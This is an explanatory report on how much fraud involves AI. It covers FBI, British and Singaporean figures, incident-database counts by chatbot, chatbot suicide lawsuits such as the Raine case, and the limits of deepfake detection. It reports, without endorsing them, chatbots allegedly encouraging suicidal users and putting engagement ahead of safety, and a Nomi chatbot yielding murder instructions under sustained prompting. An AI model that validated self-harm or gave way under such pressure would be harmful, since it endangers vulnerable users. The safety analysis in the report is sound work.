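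The press release for the update, the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), describes the $6.3 billion as "AI-enabled fraud", although the FBI's label also covers harassment and other crimes. It also states that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, as if on top of the $148.2 billion, but the FBI's overall total already includes its AI-related losses.

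The amount depends heavily on the reporting rate. The first four rates in this table appear in the March edition. The 26% comes from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of people who had lost money to an online scam, and the 5% is the upper end of the lowest rates the federation cites.

| Share of losses assumed to be reported | Estimated AI-related losses |
|---|---|
| 26% | $3.4 billion |
| 20% | $4.5 billion |
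| 14% | $6.3 billion |
| 10% | $8.9 billion |
| 5% | $17.9 billion |

The federation is too confident in calling its overall estimate a floor. It does so because most other studies found reporting rates below 14%, but the 14% is a share of incidents, and the calculation needs a share of money. The federation acknowledges that victims with larger losses may be more likely to report, and Gallup's results support this. If victims report a larger share of the money than of the incidents, dividing by 14% gives too high an answer.

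There is also an error in the other direction, because the 14% refers to the police in general, while the FBI's total includes only complaints to IC3. Gallup found that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement. It isn't clear which error is larger.

Gallup's survey allows another rough estimate of losses to AI scams. If scams with AI cost as much on average as other scams, they would account for 12% of the $68 billion total, or about $8 billion. The uncertainty in the $68 billion alone gives a range of roughly $4 billion to $14 billion. The estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the federation's $6.3 billion, but this is partly a coincidence, because the federation starts from a larger total and a smaller AI share, and includes business losses, which Gallup leaves out.

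### Figures from Britain and Singapore

The closest British equivalent to the FBI's count comes from the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the financial year 2025–26, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. As in the United States, investment fraud was the largest group, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing an investment.

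These numbers are small compared with the total. According to Humphreys, a detective superintendent, the national fraud service received 147,481 reports in the first quarter of that financial year. At that rate, the year's total would be about 590,000, and AI would feature in roughly 0.2% of reports. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts investment fraud losses at £879.8 million for the 2025 calendar year. Even if all £9.6 million in AI-related losses came from investment fraud, they would be only about 1% of that sum.

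The share of complaints linked to AI is more than ten times as high in the US as in Britain. A difference this large more likely reflects how the two services record AI than fraudsters using it more often against Americans. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related even if it mentions AI only in passing, while the British figure covers reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor.

The fivefold rise in Britain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Deepfake advertisements probably became more common, but victims also heard more about them. In December 2025, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the national reporting service, and it may record AI differently. The 193 reports are also a small base for calculating growth.

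Many British frauds also go unreported. England and Wales had about four million incidents in the year to September 2025, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*. That is nearly seven times the estimated number of reports, even though the reporting service also covers Northern Ireland.

Singapore's police do not track how many reports of deepfake impersonation they receive, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026). The ministry was answering a member of parliament who asked in July 2026 how many such reports the police had received in two years. Identifying AI-generated content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need and which may not be conclusive. The police can order online services to block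 scam content whether or not AI produced it.

Scam cases in Singapore fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell from S$1.1 billion to S$913.1 million, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Overall fraud can therefore decline while deepfakes are becoming easier to make, but these totals don't show whether deepfake scams fell too.

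### Why 81%, 12% and 2% can all be true

The percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators.

| Source | Share | What the source counted | Denominator | What it misses, and the likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 81% | 107 incidents with a reported deepfake | 132 AI frauds in the AI Incident Database | AI frauds that never reached the news, especially those using only text; probably too high |
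| Gallup | 12% | Scams that reportedly included AI or a deepfake | The costliest scam of 2025 in each of 472 US households | AI that victims did not notice; probably too low |
| FBI | 2.2% | 22,364 complaints that refer to AI | 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime | AI that victims did not notice or mention; probably too low |
| City of London Police | About 0.2% | 956 reports in which victims identified AI | Roughly 590,000 fraud reports, estimated from one quarter | AI that victims did not notice or identify; probably too low |

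Unreported crimes are also missing from both police counts, with an unclear effect on the AI share.

The 81% is a share of AI fraud alone, so it applies only to the AI cases in the other sources. If 1,000 scams matched Gallup's result, victims would report AI or a deepfake in 120 of them. If 81% of those 120 involved a deepfake, there would be about 97 deepfake scams, or just under 10% of the total. With the FBI's share in place of Gallup's, 22 of the 1,000 would involve AI and about 18 would involve a deepfake, or just under 2%.

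These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the 81% comes from a record that probably over-represents deepfakes. If deepfake incidents were ten times as likely to be recorded as other AI fraud, their actual share would be about 30%, and 36 of the 120 scams would involve a deepfake.

When victims don't notice that AI wrote a scammer's messages, the reported share of scams involving AI is too low, and the reported share of AI scams involving deepfakes is too high. Suppose fraudsters used a chatbot to write their messages in another 120 of the 1,000 scams, and no victim suspected it. The true share of scams involving AI would then be 24%, twice Gallup's figure. The 97 deepfake scams would make up about 40% of the 240 AI scams instead of 81%.

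## Why was ChatGPT named more often than any other tool?

ChatGPT was probably named most often because it was by far the most widely used chatbot in 2025, and because people who complain about a chatbot usually know which one they used. Victims of deepfake fraud seldom know what software made the fake. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which tools were used in the 107 deepfake frauds, and it doesn't show which chatbot is the most dangerous.

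### The counts by tool

Cybernews found OpenAI's ChatGPT in 35 of the 346 incidents from 2025, and xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in 11 each. TechRound and Voice&Data both report these figures and add that no tool was named in most incidents. According to TechRound, Cybernews explains this by saying that reports tend to describe outcomes.

The four counts add up to 68, but a single incident can involve several tools. In AIID incident 1279, for example, several "prominent" chatbots allegedly gave people in the UK incorrect financial guidance. The four tools therefore appear in at most 68 incidents (20%) and possibly in as few as 35 (10%).

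With so many tools unnamed, the ranking could easily miss the one used most. Suppose fraudsters had used the same voice or video generator in 36 of the 107 deepfake frauds, about a third. That generator would have been involved in more incidents than ChatGPT, but it would be missing from the ranking unless somebody had identified it.

It is also unclear what Cybernews counted as a tool. In Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026, four incidents dated 2025 have Waymo's robotaxis in the title, while two have Grok and two have Claude. Cybernews may have ranked only chatbots, or only products that the public can use directly. The press accounts don't explain its criteria, or how it treated entries that mention OpenAI but not ChatGPT.

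The number of 2025 incidents naming ChatGPT has probably grown since Cybernews published its count. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page includes Incident 1487, an allegation that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The entry has 46 reports, more than the entry for the Quantum AI investment scams. The editors added it between May and July 2026, so Cybernews could not have counted it.

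### What a named tool did

An entry can name a tool because it caused harm, somebody used it to cause harm, its developer is a defendant, or it was incidentally involved. Cybernews counts all of these cases the same way. All the incidents in this table are dated 2025.

| Incident | Tool | What reportedly happened | Part the tool played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1278 | ChatGPT | A German court found that it reproduced protected song lyrics | Cause, with its developer as defendant |
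| 1259 | ChatGPT | It encouraged a 23-year-old Texan's suicide in long conversations | Alleged cause |
| 1257 | ChatGPT | An Argentine judge used it to draft a ruling and did not disclose this | Instrument |
| 1263 | Claude | A group linked to the Chinese state used it for cyber espionage | Instrument |
| 1329 | Grok | It produced sexualised images of adults and minors without their consent | Cause and instrument |
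| 948 | ChatGPT | Phishing emails imitated its subscription service | Bystander |

The German and Texan cases each count as one incident for ChatGPT, although one concerns copyright and the other a death. The disputed output is itself the harm in the copyright case, while the Texan case would also require proof that the output contributed to what the user did. The Texan case appears to be the lawsuit that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a user of the same age, filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of product liability cases by the law firm McGuireWoods.

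In the Argentine case, a higher court reportedly annulled a criminal conviction because of how the judge had prepared the ruling. The judge bears most of the responsibility, and he could have caused much the same problem with any other chatbot, so the case is weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

The espionage campaign is a much more serious form of misuse. The attackers reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out much of the work autonomously. Anthropic itself disclosed the campaign. A developer that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds can therefore end up with more entries than one that does not. OpenAI's own analysis of conversations about mental health is likewise the subject of an entry, Incident 1253.

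Claude's other entry in the same list is Incident 1313, in which a Claude agent reportedly lost money while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. This incident adds one to Claude's total, as does the state-linked hacking campaign.

Counting entries also doesn't measure how many people each incident affected. Users of the social network X could ask Grok for an image in a reply, and Grok would generate it and post it publicly. Atherton describes such systems as "on-demand" production spaces for sexualised content. The Grok images count as one incident, however many people they depicted. That incident may not be among Grok's 11, because the editors probably added it in January, possibly after Cybernews had finished counting.

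In Incident 948, criminals emailed people fake renewal requests for a paid ChatGPT subscription and directed them to imitation login pages. The incident's title in the AI Incident Database attributes the emails "allegedly" to FraudGPT, a separate tool. ChatGPT was involved only as the brand being imitated. Cybernews may have excluded cases like this, but a simple search for "ChatGPT" would have included them.

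### ChatGPT and the deepfake frauds

Cybernews's published figures don't break down deepfake frauds by tool, so they don't show how many involved ChatGPT. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT made many of the deepfakes, because the 81% and ChatGPT's count of 35 come from the same analysis. Some coverage encourages this conclusion. The Indian technology site CIOL describes AI-generated voices and text in deepfake fraud, then reports in the next sentence that ChatGPT was the tool cited most often.

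The titles in Atherton's list point the other way. ChatGPT appears in the titles of six incidents dated 2025. Besides the lyrics, the Texan's death and the Argentine ruling, these are:

- alleged harm from medical advice in Hyderabad, India (Incident 1281)
- an immigration agent's account of using force, reportedly written with ChatGPT and contradicted by camera footage (Incident 1299)
- sensitive documents that the acting head of a US cybersecurity agency reportedly uploaded (Incident 1360)

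None of the six is a fraud or involves a deepfake. Many of the titles in the same list that describe deepfake scams identify the person impersonated, such as Elon Musk or the Greek finance minister, but none identifies the software.

Six titles are a small sample, and they may leave out details in the reports. ChatGPT appears in some frauds, such as the student-aid scheme in California. Fraudsters could also have used it to write scripts for a fake celebrity without anybody finding out. But people use ChatGPT mainly for text, whereas a deepfake needs a system that generates video, voice or images.

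Even if all 35 incidents that named ChatGPT were deepfake frauds, they would make up only a third of the 107 deepfake fraud incidents. ChatGPT was probably used to make almost none of the deepfakes, and it is unknown how often it was used to write the messages that accompanied them.

ChatGPT was named most often largely because it is easier to identify than the tools used to make deepfakes. A student who asks ChatGPT for help has an account, a history of conversations and the product's name on the screen. Someone who watches a fake Musk on Facebook sees only the finished video, so the developer often stays unknown.

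### Does popularity explain the lead?

The usual explanation for ChatGPT's lead is that it has the most users. CIOL argues that a tool millions of people use every day is more likely to be involved in misuse or misunderstanding, but gives no user numbers to test this.

OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, over 200 million more than in March, according to a plaintiffs' memorandum. The memorandum is attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which joined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs have an interest in making the product's reach look large, but the figure is OpenAI's own. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users amounted to 1.2 million people, which implies about 800 million users.

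| Period in 2025 | ChatGPT's weekly users | Incidents in the year per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| March | Roughly 500 million | 7.0 |
| August | 700 million | 5.0 |
| October | 800 million | 4.4 |

ChatGPT therefore had about five named incidents per 100 million weekly users. The other three tools had 11 incidents each, but without comparable weekly figures, their rates can be calculated only by assuming a number of users.

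| Assumed weekly users | Incidents in the year per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|
| 25 million | 44 |
| 50 million | 22 |
| 100 million | 11 |
| 220 million | 5 |
| 400 million | 2.8 |

A tool with 11 incidents and fewer than 220 million weekly users would have more incidents per user than ChatGPT had in August. Grok and Claude probably had far fewer weekly users than that in 2025. It isn't obvious who should count as a Gemini user, because Google builds Gemini into products that people use for other purposes.

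Popularity is a good explanation for why ChatGPT came first, but a poor one for the rest of the ranking. Grok, Claude and Gemini were each named in 11 incidents, compared with ChatGPT's 35. If incidents were proportional to users, each of the three would have about 31% as many users as ChatGPT. Chance could account for part of the mismatch, since a tool that averaged anywhere from about 6 to 19 incidents a year could plausibly have had 11 in one year. But the gap between 35 and 11 is too large to be due to chance alone.

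#### Other reasons a tool gets named

Incidents seem to enter the record in different ways depending on the tool. Grok answers publicly on X, so strangers can see its mistakes and take screenshots of them. In Incident 1307, for instance, it reportedly invented an identity for a civilian hero of the Bondi Beach shooting while the event was still in the news. A conversation with ChatGPT usually stays private unless the user, a relative or a lawyer makes it public.

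Lawsuits probably add a lot to ChatGPT's count. A complaint has to identify the defendant and the product, while a newspaper report of a scam doesn't have to name the tool used. Nine of the twelve lawsuits in the San Francisco order have 2025 case numbers. If each had its own entry dated 2025, they would make up about a quarter of ChatGPT's 35 incidents. One group of lawyers represented the plaintiffs in seven of the nine, so a few people's decisions about whom to sue, and when, could noticeably change the count.

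ChatGPT's name has also become shorthand for chatbots in general. Time, for example, uses "ChatGPT psychosis" for incidents in which heavy chatbot use accompanies delusions. A reporter or relative who isn't sure which chatbot somebody used may well write "ChatGPT". This could inflate the count of 35 slightly, although the mistake is unlikely in court cases that include the user's chat history.

#### Why the rate per user is not a risk rate

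A risk rate would measure how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The figure of five per 100 million doesn't measure this, mainly because the recorded incidents are a tiny and uneven selection of what happens. OpenAI estimated in October that about 1.2 million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to ChatGPT, while the entire AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents of all kinds. Most of these people may have come to no harm from the conversation, and some may have been helped, but the database contains almost no information about them.

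The selection of incidents also differs between countries. The plaintiffs' memorandum puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million, just under a tenth of the total. If half of the 35 incidents had occurred there, the American rate would be about 26 per 100 million users and the rate elsewhere about 3. That ninefold difference would almost certainly be due more to American news coverage and lawsuits than to any difference in the chatbots Americans use.

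Weekly users are a crude measure of use, too. Someone who asks one question about a recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every night, although the second person has far more opportunity to come to harm. Many of the people harmed aren't users, such as those shown in Grok's images or targeted by the hacking campaign. The count also combines incidents that a tool caused with those where someone used it to do harm or where it was only incidentally involved, so a lower rate would not necessarily mean a safer product.

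Cybernews's researchers warned that a popular or reputable tool is not necessarily safe, according to Voice&Data. That is sensible advice, but the counts by tool are not evidence for it. Comparing the tools' safety would require running the same tests on each one or measuring harm rates among similar groups of users.

### The 37 incidents of violent or unsafe content

Cybernews classed 37 incidents (11%) as violent or unsafe content and described them as the most severe category, according to TechRound. This group overlaps with the 35 incidents that named ChatGPT, but the two are not the same. Some of the unsafe content came from other chatbots, and the German copyright case, which named ChatGPT, presumably did not involve unsafe content.

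"Most severe" fairly describes the worst cases, which involve deaths. It fits the whole category less well, because the 37 cases also include tests in which nobody was hurt. The press accounts don't give the number of each.

It is also unclear how Cybernews classified sexual images of children. In Incident 1266, somebody reportedly created and sold AI-generated sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico. If Cybernews counted this only as a deepfake, the 37 leave out some of the most serious harm in the database.

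The AI tool is known in only some of the cases of violence. In Incident 1296, an attacker in Denmark reportedly got guidance from an AI system before a non-fatal assault in February 2025, but the incident's title doesn't identify the system. As with fraud, an unnamed tool may still be a well-known one.

In cases of death and self-harm, the main uncertainty is whether the chatbot caused the harm. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 lists six incidents in which families or complaints describe conversations that allegedly showed suicidal thoughts or harmful role-play before a death or serious harm. He cautions that "causality is not always established", but argues that the records still matter because they show how a chatbot can become part of a crisis.

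OpenAI treats the same problem as one of error rates. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that recent updates had reduced unsuitable responses by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. Atherton objects that this frames harm as a rare malfunction, when it could also come from a system that simulates care and keeps people engaged. If OpenAI is right, better responses to dangerous messages should solve most of the problem, but Atherton's view implies that some of the danger lies in conversations where no single message looks wrong.

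#### The Nomi test

The Nomi chatbot case is one of the milder ones in its category in actual harm. An IT professional tested the chatbot and reported that, after sustained prompting, it produced instructions for murder. Neither press account mentions a victim or an intended target. The case qualifies for the database as a near harm. It is evidence that Nomi's safeguards could fail under deliberate pressure, but not of how often they fail in ordinary use.

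Cybernews's own tests likewise found that several well-known chatbots could still produce dangerous output when a user set out to get it.

#### The Adam Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), although another family had sued the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn.

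Raine first used ChatGPT for help with homework. His family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a group that brings cases against technology companies. In the complaint, the family also accuses ChatGPT of isolating him from the people close to him. Fortune (2025) reported the family's claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety.

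OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy and argued that the full chat history supports its position. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

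These accounts don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still respond harmfully at other points in months of conversation, and something new can make a person worse even if they have been at risk for years. The number of referrals is evidence that a safeguard existed and often worked, but it doesn't show what effect the rest of the conversation had.

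The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, in the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI said some of its safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations and that it was working on the problem. This makes the family's account of failing safeguards more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the failure caused Raine's death, which is harder to prove about any suicide.

#### The lawsuit in late 2026

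The case was still undecided in early December 2026. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court had coordinated it with eleven others so that one judge could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The court also paused all twelve cases until a judge had been assigned.

Progress since then appears to have been slow. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

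The number of coordinated lawsuits has meanwhile grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Habib said that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

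A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that this rule would not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a defect in it. They also accuse the company of negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would weaken their cases but might not end them.

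On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

A judgment for OpenAI in the Raine case would probably not change ChatGPT's count. According to TechRound, the case is in the database because of the reported link between the chatbot and the death, and the editors don't require a court to confirm such a link. They might reword the entry, but it would still count as an incident naming ChatGPT.

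## Does the finding show that deepfake detection is the best defence?

No, the 81% is the share of recorded AI frauds that reportedly involved a deepfake. Whether detection is the best defence depends on whether a detector could examine the fake in time, how often it would raise false alarms, and whether a cheaper check would have stopped the payment anyway.

Compare the Cloud argues that the findings show an "urgent need" to invest in deepfake detection and layered identity checks. The case for identity checks is easier to defend than the case for deepfake detection. Nearly all of the 132 frauds also involved a payment or an attempt to get one, so the same reasoning would favour payment checks even more strongly.

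Deepfake detection could fail to prevent most AI frauds even though most involve deepfakes. As a made-up example, suppose detectors checked the deepfakes in half of the 107 deepfake frauds and recognised 90% of them, and half of the warned victims stopped. Detection would prevent about 24 frauds, or 18% of the 132.

### Four chances to stop a fraud

Most frauds go through four stages, and only some of the defences depend on recognising AI.

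| Stage | What happens | What can stop it | Must it recognise AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | An advertisement, message or call reaches the victim | Checks on advertisers, blocking of faked phone numbers | No |
| Persuasion | The victim comes to believe the identity and the story | A call to the real person, advice from a relative or colleague, a deepfake detector | Only the detector |
| Payment | The victim sends money or withdraws cash | A second approver, a bank's questions, a delay | No |
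| Recovery | The fraudsters move the money on | A freeze by the receiving bank, a court order | No |

Deepfakes are used in the first two stages. A good check at the payment stage would also catch AI frauds that don't use deepfakes, and the much larger number of frauds that reportedly involve no AI.

### How well do people recognise fakes?

People don't detect fake voices reliably enough for "listen carefully" to be useful advice. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Each clip had an even chance of being real, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes but 64.1% of the real voices, so they called more than a third of the real voices fake.

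In a 2021 version of the game, 472 players recognised 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real voices. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but the later game also drew on newer collections of real recordings, which could explain part of the drop in recognition of real voices. Recognition of fakes stayed steady overall, but players recognised only 61.3% of those made with commercial services, which fraudsters can easily get.

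Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. Players saw the correct answer after each round. Some of the rise may reflect weaker players giving up.

The players were also listening for fakes and could replay each clip, unlike a parent who answers the phone and hears a sobbing voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used scam calls. Its 22 participants judged 16 clips each and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The nine or so who had taken part in security awareness programmes averaged about 40%. The sample is too small for a reliable figure, but it gives no sign that such training helps.

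For a family emergency call, it matters more whether a clone passes for a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues in which participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites an 80% result, probably from the same study.

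Video deepfakes seem somewhat easier for people to spot. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants accepted 26.68% of manipulated clips as genuine. A fraudster who can show a video to thousands of people could succeed even if it fooled a much smaller share of them.

### How well does software recognise them?

The best software does much better than people on clean recordings. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time in their game. (Müller also works for the detection vendor Resemble AI.)

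Podonos runs a public comparison of voice detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real, and keeps the correct answers private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results for 28 systems. These five show how widely commercial products differ.

| Detector | Real voices flagged as fake | Fake voices missed |
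|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Reality Defender's figures leave out the 17% of clips it declined to judge. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which ranked first. Neural Defend ran its own model, but Podonos scored the answers, so the ranking is more independent than an ordinary vendor's claim.

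Deepfake detection is improving quickly. In an earlier round of Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Resemble's leading system was 98.05% accurate. By October the leader had reached 99.93%, with three errors in the whole set.

However, the test is in some ways easier for detectors than a real phone call. The genuine voices come from three public collections, mostly of people reading aloud, and developers may have trained their detectors on the same recordings. Podonos has released versions of the clips with phone-network distortion, but had published no results for them by the end of October.

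Free detectors are much weaker. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reports that nine open-source systems scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. One of them flagged every clip as fake.

Detectors also perform worse outside the laboratory. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. The leading products have probably improved since then, but deepfakes have also improved.

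*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes two harder tests of research systems. Both use the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes and flag real recordings at the same rate. Random guessing would give 50%. When researchers played recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, detectors that had not been trained on such material had error rates between 38% and 56%. On social media fakes in 14 languages, eleven academic detectors had error rates between 40% and 50%.

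Part of the reason is what researchers have chosen to study. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71% dealt with video of public figures, and none focused on live detection during a call. Raza argues that the field prepared for political fakes that never did the predicted damage, and should now work on phone calls. The argument is sound for family emergency calls. But fraudsters use videos of public figures in investment advertisements, so the older research may still help screen those.

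### When false alarms outnumber catches

A detector that does well on a test set can still be wrong most of the time when it flags a call as fake. Test sets usually contain about as many fakes as real recordings, but almost all calls to a bank or a family are genuine.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. The defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of genuine interactions. It therefore stops 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also interrupts 999 of the 99,900 genuine interactions. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms (8.3%) are correct.

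*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of items that are fake, *c* is the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* is the share of genuine items it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table shows how the result changes with the number of attacks and the false alarm rate. In every row, the detector catches 90% of attacks.

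| Attacks per 100,000 | Genuine interactions flagged | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Even if only one call in a thousand is fake, alarms would be useful at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which the leading system achieved on Podonos's clean clips. At Pindrop's rate of 6.2%, 100,000 calls would produce about 6,200 false alarms and 96 correct ones. Staff who deal with that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the warnings.

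Clearing a fake can be more expensive than flagging something genuine, because an employee who had doubts may stop asking questions once the detector finds nothing wrong.

### Where detection is worth having

Detection works best where fakes are common and false alarms do little harm. Suppose a company checks only the 1,000 calls in which somebody asks for an urgent payment to a new account, and 50 of those are fake. With the same 90% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 45 fakes and flag about 10 genuine calls. More than four in five alarms would be right, and each false one would take only a short phone call to resolve.

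Deepfake detection tools are reasonable to use in live meetings with several executives, because the sums are large and the employee has little time to think. A warning on the screen could prompt the employee to stop and check.

The case for detection is perhaps strongest in remote identity checks. When a stranger opens a bank account or applies for a job, the bank or employer has no phone number already on file to call and no colleague who knows the person. A Hong Kong syndicate allegedly exploited this by using composite faces to open accounts (AI Incident Database, Incident 1066). Alternatives such as branch visits cost more and put off genuine customers.

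Even here, false alarms could be a serious problem. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested image detectors on genuine smartphone photographs. When the researchers set the alarm threshold using fakes from older generators, some detectors looked accurate, and one wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the photographs. When they used modern fakes instead, the detectors wrongly flagged between 17% and 91%. These were general image detectors, and commercial identity checks also use other signals, but a bank should test any product on its own customers' photographs before relying on it.

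Detectors can also help platforms find copies of a fake advertisement and help investigators after a fraud. In both cases, a person can review the result before anyone acts on it.

### Call-backs and second approvers

A call-back means ending the conversation and calling the person on a number already on file. It works however good the imitation is, and even if the caller ID is faked, because the fraudsters don't control the real person's phone. Speaking to her real daughter kept Sharon Brightwell from making a second payment.

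The evidence for call-backs comes from cases like hers and the logic of the method, not from controlled trials. The logic is strong, but people have to make the call, and fraudsters try to prevent it by inventing deadlines, demanding secrecy or claiming that the police have confiscated the daughter's phone. A family or company that agrees on the rule beforehand is more likely to follow it.

Call-backs protect much less against the celebrity investment offers that dominate the deepfake frauds in the database. George Hendricks, for example, had no known number to call for Elon Musk. Someone in his position could still ask a bank or a relative about the offer.

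Requiring a second approver for a payment helps if the approver checks the request independently. If the approver only confirms that the first person asked for the payment, fraudsters still have to deceive just one person. They can also deceive both people, as the Fideuram fraud shows.

### Screening advertisements

The best time to stop fraud that uses mass advertising is before anybody sees the advertisements. Platforms can do this, but they also earn money from the advertisements they accept.

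Incident 1268 concerns internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold.

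Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. Stone also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did not give Reuters a corrected figure.

The 10% includes banned goods and scams that use no AI, so it doesn't measure deepfake fraud. But it suggests that better deepfake detection would not be enough. A 95% threshold protects legitimate advertisers from false alarms, but it lets through an advertiser who is, say, 80% likely to be a fraudster. Even with a more accurate detector, Meta would still have to decide where to set the threshold, which is a business decision.

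Platforms can also verify who is paying for a financial advertisement and whether they have a licence. These checks would apply equally to a deepfake of a Swedish investor and a still photograph with a false quotation. Fraudsters can respond with stolen identities or hijacked accounts, so verification would mainly make fraud more expensive rather than prevent it.

### Delays and reimbursement by banks

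A bank can hold an unusual payment while it asks the customer about it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the victim time to talk to someone, which fraudsters rely on preventing. Delays are less useful in a long romance fraud, where the victim may defend the payments for months.

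Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraudulent domestic transfers, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Reimbursement comes after the loss, but it gives both banks a financial reason to look for suspicious payments and accounts. The rules don't cover cash or international transfers, so a similar scheme in the United States wouldn't cover Brightwell's box of cash. It also wouldn't cover money that a victim converts to cryptocurrency before sending it on.

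### Content Credentials

Content Credentials help honest people show where a file came from, rather than trying to detect fakes. A camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin and changes, then signs it cryptographically. If someone alters the file or the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

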